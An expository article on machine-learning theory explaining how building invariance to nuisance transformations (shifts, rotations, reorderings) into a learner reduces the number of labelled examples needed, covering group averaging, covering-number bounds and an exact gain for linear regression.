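# How invariance to nuisance transformations reduces the number of labelled examples a learner needs

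## Nuisance transformations, groups and sample complexity

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label giving the right answer, such as the word "cup", and the program has to find a rule that also gives the right label for photographs outside the training set. Somebody usually has to supply the labels by hand, measurement or compute-intensive simulation, so the number a method needs matters in practice as well as in theory.

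A nuisance transformation is a change to an input that leaves its correct label unchanged. Suppose an image of p × p pixels shows one small cup on a plain background, and the cup fits inside a window of k × k pixels that could be anywhere in the frame. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, use a case like this to argue about sample size. The cup's position is a nuisance in this task, and moving the cup is a nuisance transformation, because it is still a cup wherever it appears. But a computer stores an image as a list of pixel values, and a cup in the top left corner occupies none of the same entries as one in the bottom right. For a method that compares images pixel by pixel, a label for the first image is therefore nearly worthless for classifying the second.

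Distance, viewpoint and lighting are nuisances of the same sort. Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2014), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, conjectured that handling such transformations is the key to recognising objects from very few labelled examples, as children and monkeys can. Stating that conjecture precisely enough to prove or refute it requires terms from algebra and statistics.

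### Groups and orbits

A list of four numbers is a simpler example than a photograph because it is short enough to write out. The nuisance transformation here is a cyclic shift, which moves the last entry to the front and every other entry one place to the right, so (1,1,0,0) becomes (0,1,1,0). The list can be shifted by zero, one, two or three places, and shifting it by four restores the original list.

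These four shifts form a group, which is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo without leaving the set. A group must meet four conditions. Any two shifts in a row must equal a shift in the set. For example, shifting by three places and then by two is a shift by five, which is the same as a shift by one. When one combines three shifts in order, the result must not depend on which neighbouring pair one combines first. One element must do nothing (the shift by zero), and every element must have an inverse in the set (a shift by three undoes a shift by one). The number of elements, written |G|, is 4 here.

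Shifts form a group here because the image wraps around. In a photograph with hard edges, no further shift can bring back an object that has slid out of the frame. Some nuisance transformations do not form a group even away from the edges. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio give the example of images of an object rotating in three dimensions. A picture of a cup does not show its far side, so no operation on the pixels alone can rotate that side into view.

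The orbit of an input is everything that the group's transformations can turn it into. The orbit of (1,1,0,0) has four members:

(1,1,0,0), (0,1,1,0), (0,0,1,1), (1,0,0,1).

The orbit of (1,0,1,0) has only two, (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1), because a shift by two places reproduces the list. Every list belongs to exactly one orbit, so the orbits divide up the whole space of inputs without overlap. Now count each orbit as a single point. The result is the quotient space. If the entries can only be 0 or 1, there are sixteen lists, and they fall into six orbits, of sizes 1, 4, 4, 2, 4 and 1. (Sixteen divided by |G| would be four. The small orbits account for the difference.)

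A distance between inputs also defines a distance on the quotient space. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition: the distance between two orbits is the smallest distance reachable by transforming a member of one while holding a member of the other fixed. For example, if the distance between two lists is the number of places where they differ, then (1,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) are three apart. A shift turns the first into (0,0,1,0), which differs from the second in one place, so their orbits are one apart.

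A function is invariant if transforming the input never changes its output, so f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the group. The sum of the four entries is invariant under shifts, but the first entry is not. A function is equivariant if transforming the input transforms its output in a matching way. An example is the function that subtracts from each entry the entry on its left, counting the last entry as the left neighbour of the first. It sends (1,1,0,0) to (1,0,−1,0), and it sends the shifted list (0,1,1,0) to (0,1,0,−1), which is the old output shifted by one place. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output does not change.

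### Averaging over a group

Any function at all can yield an invariant one. Apply it to every transformed version of the input and take the mean:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(gx), with the sum over all g in G.

As an example of group averaging, let f be the product of the first two entries of a four-entry list. This function is not invariant to cyclic shifts, because it equals 1 on (1,1,0,0) and 0 on (0,1,1,0). Over the four shifts of (1,1,0,0), f takes the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its average is 1/4. The average is the same for the other three lists in that orbit.

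To prove that f̄ is invariant, we replace x with hx, where h is any element of the group. The terms of the sum become f(ghx). As g runs through the whole group, so does gh, because h has an inverse. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order, and f̄(hx) = f̄(x).

The original function determines whether its average over the group separates two orbits. The product of the first two entries averages to 1/4 on (1,1,0,0) and to 0 on (1,0,1,0), so its average separates their orbits. The first entry alone averages to 1/2 on both, so its average does not separate them.

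Rotations come in a continuum, so there is no finite sum to take. The replacement is an integral under the Haar measure, which for a group such as the rotations is just the uniform distribution over its elements; for rotations of the plane, pick an angle at random with no angle favoured. The average becomes

f̄(x) = ∫ f(gx) dλ(g),

where λ is the Haar measure. The defining property of λ is that composing a uniformly random element with any fixed h gives a uniformly random element again. That does the job that reordering did in the finite case, and the same one-line proof goes through. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, work the example through for points in the plane at distance r from the origin and angle θ. Averaging over rotations integrates θ away and leaves a function of r only. The function r³ cos θ averages to zero everywhere.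 They also note that averaging works as a test, because a function is invariant exactly when averaging leaves it unchanged. A modified average, which applies the inverse transformation to each output before taking the mean, gives equivariant functions instead.

A uniform probability distribution exists only on compact groups, which are roughly those that don't extend to infinity. All finite groups are compact, and so are rotations. Shifts along an infinite line are not, since no probability distribution can be spread evenly over an infinite length.

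### How many examples are enough

In the standard statistical setting, the learner receives pairs of inputs and labels drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. The expected error of a predictor is its average penalty over that distribution, for instance the average squared difference between prediction and label. The learner picks its predictor from a set of functions called the hypothesis class H, such as all linear functions of the pixels or all functions that a given neural network can compute as its weights vary.

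The excess error is the expected error of the learned predictor minus that of the best possible predictor. Part of it arises because the class may lack a function close to the best possible predictor, and more data cannot reduce this part. The rest arises because the learner, working from a limited sample, may not choose the best function in the class. Cucker and Smale (2001), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning*, call this second part the sample error, and more examples reduce it. The sample complexity is the number of labelled examples needed to bring the error within a tolerance ε of the best the class can do, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the class contains the best possible predictor, this is also the number needed to bring the excess error below ε with that probability.

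The number of labelled examples needed depends on the size of the function class. The size of a finite class is the number of functions in it. For example, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign yes or no to the sixteen lists of four zeros and ones, but only 2⁶ = 64 of them are invariant under cyclic shifts. Most classes are infinite, so functions that are nearly alike are counted as one. The distance between two functions is the largest gap between their predictions on any input, and the covering number N(H, r) is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together cover the class H.

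Here is how the covering number gets into the sample size. For a single fixed function, the average error on m random examples is close to the expected error, and the probability of a discrepancy larger than ε shrinks exponentially, roughly like exp(−c·m·ε²) for some constant c. But the learner chooses its function after looking at the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for the whole class at once. Cover the class with N balls. The chance that any of the N centres has a large discrepancy is at most N times the chance for one, and every other function sits so close to a centre that its errors hardly differ. Set N·exp(−c·m·ε²) equal to δ, solve for m, and the standard bound appears: the number of examples that suffices is proportional to

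(1/ε²) · log(N/δ).

Cucker and Smale give the version with constants. If no prediction in the class misses a label by more than M, and σ² is the largest variance of the squared error over the class, it is enough to have

m ≥ [8(4σ² + M²ε/3) / ε²] · [ln(2N) + ln(1/δ)],

with N the covering number at radius ε/(16M). Halving the tolerated error therefore costs about four times as many examples. For a convex class, one that contains every weighted average of its members, they improve the factor 1/ε² to 1/ε, with a larger constant.

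The covering number N enters the bound through its logarithm, so dividing N by four subtracts only ln 4, about 1.4, from the bracket, which is negligible if the class is large. A substantial saving requires ln N to shrink by a sizeable fraction. Cucker and Smale show that for a ball of radius R in a space of functions with D adjustable coefficients, ln N is at most D·ln(4R/r), so cutting the number of coefficients cuts the bound nearly in proportion. For the yes-or-no rules on sixteen lists, invariance lowers ln N from 16 ln 2 to 6 ln 2, or from about 11.1 to 4.2.

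Some authors cover the inputs instead of the functions, and the two covering numbers enter the bounds differently. Sverdlov and colleagues study functions that cannot change too fast from one input to the next, and bound the gap between training error and expected error. The main term of their bound is the square root of the ratio of 2N ln 2 to the number of examples, where N is now the number of balls needed to cover the input space. N appears without a logarithm because N separate patches of input allow 2ᴺ different yes-or-no rules, and the logarithm of 2ᴺ is N ln 2. They prove that for a finite group the covering number of the input space is at most |G| times that of the quotient space. (For the sixteen lists and a very small radius, this gives 16 ≤ 4 × 6.) So dividing the covering number of the inputs by |G| can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of |G|, while dividing the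 covering number of the hypothesis class by |G| subtracts only ln |G| from the bracket.

These results are all upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so a smaller bound for invariant models doesn't show that ordinary models need more examples. Elesedy and Zaidi raise this objection to earlier theory. On many common distributions, standard training might approach an invariant predictor on its own, in which case building in the invariance would gain nothing.

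### Three assumptions that often travel together

"The problem is shift-invariant" can mean that the label is invariant (x and its shifted version gx have the same true label), that the input distribution is invariant (x and gx are equally likely to occur), or that the model is invariant (it gives the same prediction for x and gx). Invariance of the label and of the input distribution are facts about the world that hold or fail regardless of the model, whereas invariance of the model is a design decision.

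Authors often assume more than one kind of invariance at once. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, attribute the success of convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, to the labels and the data distribution both being approximately invariant to shifts. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, distinguish these two assumptions. They argue that methods that build in a symmetry explicitly assume that the labels are invariant under it, while nearly all the theorems about the benefit also assume that every member of an orbit is equally likely. Their examples are a baseball, which appears in photographs at any orientation, and a coffee mug, which is still a mug upside down but mostly appears upright with the handle at the side.

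For example, suppose a four-number list is labelled "yes" if two ones sit next to each other, counting the two ends as neighbours. This label is invariant under shifts. Now suppose the only lists that ever occur are (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), never shifted. A model that uses only the second entry is then right every time, although it is not invariant and would get (0,0,1,1) wrong. An invariant model saves no labelled examples here, because the nuisance never varies in the data.

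Real data can be close to that extreme. Lawrence and colleagues propose checking this by applying random transformations to half of a dataset and training a small network to tell the transformed half from the untouched half. If the input distribution is invariant to the transformations, no classifier can beat 50% accuracy in the long run. On QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small organic molecules with computed properties, the classifier distinguished randomly rotated molecules from untouched ones with 98.3% accuracy. Labels such as energy are invariant, since rotating a molecule doesn't change them, but the orientations in the dataset are far from random. This is probably because the software that generated the molecular structures has options that align them by default.

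An invariant method can then do worse than an ordinary one even though the labels are invariant. Lawrence and colleagues prove this for a form of linear regression in which features that depend on orientation correlate strongly with features that do not. An invariant method discards the orientation-dependent features, and some usable information with them. The proof shows only that invariance can do harm. On QM9, training on rotated copies helped or did no significant harm for nearly all the properties they tried.

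### Early work

The idea of building a symmetry into a learning machine goes back at least to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969), which contains a group invariance theorem for simple networks. Shawe-Taylor (1991), in *Threshold Network Learning in the Presence of Equivalences*, extended part of it to networks with several layers and derived sample sizes for networks in which all connections in a class must share one weight. His bound has the same form as the one for an ordinary network, but counts these classes instead of individual weights. Wood and Shawe-Taylor (1996), in *Representation theory and invariant neural networks*, gave a general method for constructing a network invariant under any finite group of linear transformations.

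Yaser Abu-Mostafa, at Caltech, treated invariance as a form of prior knowledge. He called any known property of the target function a "hint". In *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1992) he expressed an invariance as unlabelled pairs of inputs x and x′ on which the target must agree, and penalised the squared difference between the model's two predictions. Fyfe's thesis under his supervision, *Invariance hints and the VC dimension* (1992), explicitly aimed to substitute examples of the invariance for examples of the function. A true hint cannot exclude the target function, because the target satisfies it, as Abu-Mostafa noted in *How Hints Affect Learning*. This is an advantage over ordinary regularisation, which restricts a model for the sake of simplicity and may exclude the target by accident.

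Abu-Mostafa's *Hints and the VC Dimension* (1993) connected hints to sample size through the VC dimension, an older measure of a class's size. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign yes and no in every possible combination. He worked out how a hint changes that number, and how many examples of the hint itself a learner needs to learn it. Restricting a class to its invariant functions can never raise its VC dimension, since a smaller set of functions cannot produce more combinations. For the class of all yes-or-no rules on the sixteen lists, invariance under shifts lowers the VC dimension from 16 to 6, the number of orbits.

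## The argument that removing a nuisance saves examples

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel of an image by a weight and adds up the results. If a cup can appear anywhere in the frame, the classifier has to learn suitable weights for every part of the frame from labelled examples. In 2014 Anselmi and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about how many examples removing the cup's position from the problem saves. They restated the argument in 2015 with cleaner notation.

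### Centring the object

In the earlier example, each image has p × p pixels, with one object in a window of k × k pixels and a background of zeros. The learner chooses among linear functions of the pixels, so it has d = p² weights to set. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most 1, the logarithm of the covering number at radius ε is about d·ln(1/ε), so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d. If all the inputs lie in a subspace of s dimensions, the part of the weight vector orthogonal to that subspace never affects a prediction, so s replaces d in both estimates.

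If two window positions do not overlap, an image with an object in one and an image with an object in the other share no non-zero pixels. The two images are therefore orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. The images with an object in a given window span a subspace of k² dimensions. The frame fits (p/k)² non-overlapping windows, and their subspaces are mutually orthogonal, so together they span (p/k)² · k² = p² dimensions, which is the whole space. Windows that straddle two or more of these add no dimensions.

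For a linear learner, orthogonality means that the weights it applies to a cup in the top left corner do not affect its prediction for a cup at the bottom right, so it has to learn to recognise cups separately in each window.

Suppose next that an oracle shifts every image so that the object is in the centre. All the images then lie in a single subspace of s = k² dimensions, and the number of examples needed falls by a factor of d/s = (p/k)².

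With p = 100 and k = 20, the frame holds 5 × 5 = 25 separate windows. The linear learner works in 10,000 dimensions without the oracle and 400 with it, a factor of 25 fewer. At a radius of 0.1, the logarithm of the covering number drops from about 23,000 to about 920. If 2,000 labelled images were enough for the centred problem, the corresponding number for the original problem would be 50,000 by this argument.

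The factor is much smaller than the number of positions. A 20 × 20 window fits inside a 100 × 100 frame in 81 × 81 = 6,561 ways, but windows one pixel apart share most of their pixels, so much of what a linear learner finds out at one position carries over to the next. The two numbers coincide only if the object is a single pixel, and then the saving is p². The 2014 paper works through this single-pixel case in its supplement. (The formula printed there gives order p² as the sample complexity of the invariant representation, while the text beside it gives order 1, which is the figure that fits.)

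The count leaves out the work needed to build the oracle. Anselmi and colleagues propose that an invariant representation, learned without labels, can do the oracle's job. In the 2014 abstract, they call the general claim, which covers scaling and other transformations, a conjecture "proved in specific cases". They prove it for translation. For groups in which the order of two transformations never matters, they suggest repeating the analysis with a Fourier transform on the group, and they conjecture that wavelets could extend it further.

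The 2015 paper adds, without proof, that a similar conclusion holds for non-linear hypothesis classes. It cannot hold for all of them, because if every function in a class already ignores the object's position, centring the object does not reduce the number of labelled examples needed.

### Cars and airplanes

The theorem does not show how hard the centred problem is. In 2014 Anselmi and colleagues distinguished two cases. Recognising one particular car is difficult only because its image changes with position, distance, viewpoint and light, so removing those changes removes the whole difficulty. When the task is to tell cars from airplanes, an oracle of this kind cannot remove all the difficulty, because a van and a sports car look different even from the same angle.

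They tested the second case with images of 440 objects, rendered from three-dimensional computer models. In the unrectified images, the objects varied in position, scale, direction of illumination and rotation about any axis, including in depth. All of these were fixed in the rectified images. The classifier was a nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels, which gives each test image the label of the training image that correlates with it most strongly. Each test used 74 randomly chosen images, and the researchers repeated the procedure over 100 splits into training and test sets. One training image per class was enough for good performance on the rectified images.

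That is evidence that, for cars and airplanes, most of the difficulty at the pixel level came from the nuisances and much less came from the variety within each category. The theorem doesn't establish this, and Anselmi and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive".

The experiment does not test the factor (p/k)², because a nearest-neighbour rule isn't linear, so the count of dimensions does not apply to it, and because the experiment removed all the nuisances at once instead of position alone. The researchers could also rectify the images perfectly, since they had three-dimensional models and could render each object however they liked, which is not possible with photographs. Cars and airplanes also have very different outlines, which helps any method that compares pixels once the objects are lined up, so distinguishing two kinds of car would have been a harder test.

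### Two learners with different targets

Anselmi and colleagues (2015) note that the images obtained by translation form a low-dimensional surface inside a very high-dimensional space. A cup's position has two coordinates, horizontal and vertical, so the orbit of one cup image is a two-dimensional surface, although no low-dimensional flat subspace contains it. Similarly, the orbit of the four-entry list (1,0,0,0) under cyclic shifts has only four points, but they span all four dimensions.

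Centring therefore gives a much smaller reduction when we count parameters instead of spanned dimensions. It takes 400 numbers to describe the object in the window and two more to give the window's position, so centring reduces 402 dimensions to 400. The covering number of the image set also changes little on a log scale. The uncentred images are 6,561 shifted copies of the centred ones, so covering them takes at most 6,561 times as many balls, which raises the logarithm by at most 8.8 from about 920. The jump from 400 to 10,000 comes from the linear learner, which has a separate weight for every pixel and no way to represent a cup as the same object after it shifts.

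A more serious difficulty is that invariance restricts what a linear learner can learn at all. Suppose a linear function f gives the same output for every cyclic shift of an image x. Then f(x) equals the average of f over all the shifted images, and because f is linear, this equals f applied to the average of those images. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a linear invariant function therefore depends on its input only through the group average. For cyclic shifts, that average is a flat field of one colour, so the function can use only the average colour of the image.

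A classifier's outputs need to be on the correct side of a threshold, but they don't need to be equal at every position. Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*, proved that this looser requirement hardly helps. A linear rule can classify whole orbits correctly if and only if a linear rule can classify their centres, where the centre of an orbit is the average of its members.

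A linear learner cannot learn whether the two ones in a list such as (1,1,0,0) or (1,0,1,0) are neighbours, however many examples it gets. Suppose a linear rule put every cyclic shift of (1,1,0,0) above some threshold and every cyclic shift of (1,0,1,0) below it. Its average output would then be higher over the shifts of the first list than over those of the second. But because the rule is linear and the shifts of either list average to (½,½,½,½), the two average outputs must be equal, so no such rule exists.

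Farrell and colleagues also count how many labellings remain possible. Let P objects be in general position (no special relations among them), and let N₀ be the number of dimensions that every transformation in the group leaves fixed. The fraction of yes-or-no labellings that a linear rule can get right on every transformed copy is

2^(1−P) · Σ C(P−1, j), with the sum over j from 0 to N₀ − 1,

where C(P−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from P − 1. Cyclic shifts of an image leave only one dimension fixed, the one in which all pixels are equal, and a threshold adds another, so N₀ = 2.

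For ten objects, the formula gives 20 of the 1,024 possible labellings. One can check this by ranking the objects by total brightness and counting the ways to cut the ranking and call one side "yes". After centring, the learner has 400 weights and can produce all 1,024 labellings.

The two learners in the argument are therefore approximating different functions. Sample complexity counts the examples needed to come close to the best function in the class, and the best linear function of an uncentred image may be little better than guessing. The 2015 paper says that the learner with the oracle needs (p/k)² fewer examples "to achieve the same accuracy", but that holds only if each learner is compared with the best function in its own class. In absolute terms, the learner without the oracle may never reach the other's accuracy. Centring is a non-linear operation, so it lets a linear learner express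 more functions as well as reducing what it has to learn. A fair comparison of sample sizes would need two classes that both contain the target function.

(The theorem of Farrell and colleagues requires images that wrap around. With hard edges the shifts no longer form a group and the averaging proof fails, though a linear score that stays exactly the same wherever the object sits must still give all pixels the same weight. Otherwise moving a single bright pixel one place would change it.)

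### Counting orbits instead of dimensions

If the argument doesn't depend on linear functions, we have to measure the inputs themselves. Mroueh, Voinea and Poggio (2015) gave a simple version in *Learning with Group Invariant Features*, splitting the input set into a core set, which contains representatives of the orbits, and the transformed copies of its members. If the labels, the input distribution and the predictor are all invariant, the expected error over the whole input set reduces to an expression over the core set, so a learner can train on the core set and the result also holds for the copies. If the input set is finite and the core set is a fraction α of it, at most that fraction of the inputs needs labels. For the sixteen lists of zeros and ones, α is 6/16.

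This limits how many different inputs a learner could need. It does not show how the error falls as the number of examples grows, and it does not account for similarities between orbits.

In *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (2016), Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues describe the input space as a base space, such as the set of centred images, together with T transformations of it. The transformations do not have to form a group. They bound the gap between a classifier's error on its training examples and its expected error.

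Their theorem has two conditions. The classifier must be stable, meaning that its list of class scores never moves further than the input does. It must also classify the training examples with a margin γ: on every one of them, the score of the correct class has to exceed every other score by at least γ/√2. With m examples and Y classes, the gap is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

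√(2 ln 2 · Y · N / m) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

N is the number of balls of radius γ/2 needed to cover the whole input space for an ordinary classifier, but only the base space for an invariant one.

In the proof for the invariant case, N balls cover the base space, and each ball together with all its transformed copies forms one cell, so the N cells cover every possible input. Because the classifier is invariant, a training example and any other input in the same cell can be compared by undoing their transformations, which brings them close together inside the original ball. Stability then keeps their scores close, and the margin ensures that so small a difference cannot change the predicted class. The classifier is therefore right on the whole cell, provided the cell contains only one class, and the number of examples needed depends on the number of cells.

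Sokolić and colleagues prove that the bound shrinks by a factor of at least √T if two further conditions hold. First, images that have undergone different transformations must be more than γ apart, even if they started from different members of the base space. Second, no transformation may bring two images closer together. Since the main term depends on N/m, shrinking the bound by a factor of √T amounts to reducing the number of examples needed by a factor of T.

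Four shapes on a grid of 16 × 16 pixels illustrate the theorem: a cross, a circle, a corner and a curve. The grid has 256 cyclic translations, and a numerical check confirmed that the shifted images stay far enough apart for any ball radius below 0.375. The bound is therefore 16 times smaller for a translation-invariant classifier. Adding rotations by 90 degrees, and keeping only the corner and the curve, gives 1,024 transformations and a factor of 32 for ball radii below 0.26. But for the cross and the circle under the four rotations alone, the factor is 1, because rotating either shape by 90 degrees leaves it unchanged.

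The separation condition is strict. Blank images violate it because shifting them changes nothing, and nearly blank images violate it too. Large smooth objects may also violate it, since moving one by a single pixel may change the image by less than γ. For the 20 × 20 object in its 100 × 100 frame, the theorem could at best justify a factor of 6,561, the number of possible positions, compared with 25 from the linear argument. The actual reduction in the covering number depends on how many of those positions are distinguishable at the scale set by the margin.

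Sverdlov and colleagues give an example where the effect of scale can be calculated. The inputs are sets of n points in a unit cube, and the nuisance is the order in which a computer lists the points. For ten points in the plane there are 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. Cutting the unit square into four quarters, and treating two lists as alike if their points fall into the same quarters in the same order, gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 balls of radius ¼. If the order is irrelevant, only the number of points in each quarter matters, and there are 286 ways to distribute ten points over four quarters. The covering number falls by a factor of about 3,700, far less than the number of orderings, because many orderings differ only by swapping points in the same quarter, which makes no difference at this radius.

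The same paper also supports a version of the centring oracle. For sets of points that may sit anywhere in space, Sverdlov and colleagues prove that moving each set's mean to the origin exactly preserves the distances between orbits. Covering the centred sets therefore takes the same number of balls as covering the quotient space, and their bound is as good for a model that centres its inputs as for an invariant one.

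These bounds depend heavily on dimension, because the covering number N of the inputs appears in them without a logarithm. Covering a ball in s dimensions takes at least 2^s balls of half its radius, so if the centred 20 × 20 images fill a ball in 400 dimensions, N is more than 10¹²⁰. The gap between training error and expected error can never exceed 1, and the formula gives a value below 1 only when m is larger than N, which is far beyond the size of any dataset.

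Dividing N by the size of a finite set of transformations does not change the exponent. The bound is therefore useful only if the base space has few effective dimensions or the margin is so wide that a few large balls cover it. A continuous group can lower the exponent, because the quotient space may have fewer dimensions than the input space. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) counts this reduction as a separate source of savings.

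### Smaller bounds and smaller errors

The four shapes on the 16 × 16 grid are simple enough to compare the bound with the truth. Suppose each shape is its own class and needs its own ball. The main term of the bound then falls below 0.1 with about 2,200 examples for an invariant classifier and about 568,000 for an ordinary one.

But the problem contains only 4 × 256 = 1,024 different images. If all are equally likely, an invariant learner that treats each orbit as one point has to see each shape once, which takes about eight random draws on average. A learner that memorises images needs about 7,700 draws on average to see all 1,024. Both bounds are far too high, and their ratio of 256 is well below the ratio of these two averages, which is over 900.

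The theorem by Sokolić and colleagues compares two upper bounds on the error. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error, since two quantities with upper bounds of 100 and 10 may both be 5. They nevertheless state the result as one about the error itself, which for an invariant method "may be up to a factor √T smaller". The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) repeats it in that form.

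They checked the prediction on trained networks. They rotated each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by a random multiple of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, which gives 2, 4 or 8 possible rotations. They then trained an ordinary convolutional network and an invariant one on between 1,000 and 50,000 images. The second was made invariant by passing every rotated copy of an image through the same layers and averaging the results.

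The invariant network was more accurate in every comparison, and the ratio of the two gaps roughly followed √T. However, the ordinary network generalised worse than the theory predicted with few training images and better with many. Sokolić and colleagues conjecture that the ordinary network learns to be partly invariant when it has enough examples.

Elesedy and Zaidi base their objection on the same possibility, that stochastic gradient descent (the usual method of training neural networks, by small corrections computed from a few examples at a time) may favour nearly invariant predictors whatever the architecture. The invariant class's lower VC dimension does not rule this out, because it implies only that the class generalises better on some distribution, which may never arise in practice.

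The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its functions can fit labels assigned by coin flips, and it plays much the same role in generalisation bounds as a covering number. Elesedy and Zaidi prove that when the input distribution is invariant, replacing every function in a class by its group average lowers this complexity by some amount between zero and the complexity of what the averaging removes. Because the theorem allows a reduction of zero, it does not establish a strict benefit. Establishing one requires calculating the difference between the expected errors of an ordinary predictor and its invariant counterpart on the same problem, as Elesedy and Zaidi went on to do for linear regression.

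## A strict gain, proved in linear regression

Elesedy and Zaidi compare a trained predictor f with the invariant predictor f̄ obtained by averaging f over the group. The first half of their argument applies to any predictor, and the second half quantifies the gain for linear predictors.

### What averaging deletes

We can write f = f̄ + f⊥, where the remainder f⊥ averages to zero over every orbit. For example, if f is the product of the first two entries, its average over the four cyclic shifts of (1,1,0,0) is ¼, so f⊥ takes the values ¾, −¼, −¼ and −¼ on those lists, which sum to zero.

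Suppose the input distribution is invariant, so these four lists are equally likely. An invariant function h has a single value on the whole orbit, and f⊥ averages to zero there, so h·f⊥ also averages to zero. The same is true on every other orbit. Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the inputs, so f⊥ is orthogonal to every invariant function. Any predictor is therefore the sum of an invariant part and an orthogonal part that averages to zero on every orbit, and group averaging removes the orthogonal part.

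The gain then follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Let each label be f*(x) plus noise with mean zero, where f* is invariant. The difference f − f* is the sum of f̄ − f*, which is invariant, and f⊥, which is orthogonal to it. Their mean squares add up:

E[(f − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f⊥)²],

where E stands for the average over the inputs. Averaging lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of f⊥. On the orbit of (1,1,0,0) this is 3/16, whatever value the target has there. The reduction is zero only if f was already invariant, apart from inputs that have no chance of occurring. The same proof works for equivariant targets with the modified average.

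The split fails if the input distribution is not invariant. Elesedy (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Machine Learning*, gives a minimal example by Sheheryar Zaidi. The only possible inputs are (1,1) and (−1,1), and the group flips the sign of the first coordinate. The function x₂ is invariant, and the function x₁ averages to zero over the group. Their product is 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, so the two functions are orthogonal only if both inputs are equally likely.

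The exact equality also depends on the squared error. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) gives a weaker result for other losses in an elasticity problem, where a model predicts the stress in a body from the load on it, and reflecting the load reflects the stress. If the loss is convex and doesn't change when the prediction and the true stress are both reflected, then averaging the prediction for each load with the reflection of the prediction for the reflected load never raises the expected error, though it may not lower it.

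### The formula for linear regression

The mean square of f⊥ depends on the function the learning algorithm produces. Nobody can calculate it in advance for a neural network, but Elesedy and Zaidi were able to for linear regression. In their setting, each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and the same variance σ_X². The group acts by linear transformations that preserve lengths, such as rotations, reflections and reorderings of the coordinates, and these leave the Gaussian distribution unchanged. The label is an invariant linear function of the input, with weight vector θ, plus noise of variance σ².

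The learner fits its weights to n examples by least squares. With fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, and the learner takes the shortest. Elesedy and Zaidi chose this rule because it reflects the solution that gradient descent tends to reach in linear models with more weights than examples.

Averaging a linear function over the group gives another linear function. The d dimensions of weight vectors therefore split into d₀ dimensions of invariant ones and d − d₀ dimensions that averaging deletes. The expected gain is

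σ² · r(n,d) · (d − d₀) + a noiseless term,

with

- r(n,d) = 1/(n − d − 1) if n > d + 1,
- r(n,d) = n/(d(d − n − 1)) if n < d − 1.

When there are many examples, each of the d dimensions adds σ²/(n − d − 1) to the excess error of ordinary least squares. Label noise causes errors in the fitted weights, and these errors are equally large in all directions on average because the inputs vary equally in all directions. Deleting a dimension whose true weight is zero removes that dimension's contribution to the excess error.

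For n between d − 1 and d + 1, the expected gain is infinite unless the fitted function is already invariant. The training inputs then barely vary in some direction, so a little label noise can produce very large weights along it. This matches double descent, in which test error peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of weights and falls on either side.

The noiseless term is zero once n is at least d, since least squares then recovers θ exactly from labels without noise. For n < d − 1 it equals

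σ_X² · ‖θ‖² · (d − d₀) · n(d − n) / (d(d − 1)(d + 2)).

With too few examples, the shortest solution is the projection of θ onto the span of the training inputs. That span is randomly oriented, so the projection of an invariant vector is usually not invariant, and averaging removes the non-invariant part. For the 30 cyclic shifts of a list of 30 numbers and ten noiseless examples, averaging lowers the ordinary predictor's expected error from two thirds of the variance of the labels to about 0.46 of it.

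### Thirty shifts and one sign flip

With d = 30 and n = 100, ordinary least squares has an excess error of about 0.43 (30/69) times the noise variance.

A linear function that is invariant under the 30 cyclic shifts can depend only on the average of the entries. The invariant linear functions therefore form a one-dimensional space, so averaging over the shifts removes 29 dimensions and the excess error falls to 1/69, about 0.014. Suppose instead that the group contains only the identity and a sign flip of the first coordinate. An invariant linear function must then give that coordinate zero weight but can weight the other 29 freely, so averaging removes one dimension and the excess error falls only to 29/69.

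It would be natural to put the difference down to the size of the group, since 30 is more than two. Three further cases show otherwise: the trivial group, a two-element group that flips the signs of 29 coordinates at once, and the group of all reorderings, which Elesedy and Zaidi use as one of their two extreme examples. (The single sign flip is the other.)

| Group | Elements | Invariant dimensions | Excess error after averaging, n = 100 | Examples ordinary least squares needs to match it |
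|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial group | 1 | 30 | 30/69 | 100 |
| Flip one sign | 2 | 29 | 29/69 | 103 |
| Flip 29 signs together | 2 | 1 | 1/69 | 2,101 |
| Cyclic shifts | 30 | 1 | 1/69 | 2,101 |
| All reorderings | about 2.7 × 10³² | 1 | 1/69 | 2,101 |

The gain depends on the group only through the number of dimensions that averaging deletes. The cyclic shifts happen to cut the error by a factor of |G|, but a group with two elements and a group with more than 10³² elements cut it by the same factor as the shifts do.

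The last column gives the gain in labelled examples. A factor of 21 is a large saving, but the saving is largest where there is least to learn, since the task in the last three rows reduces to estimating a single number.

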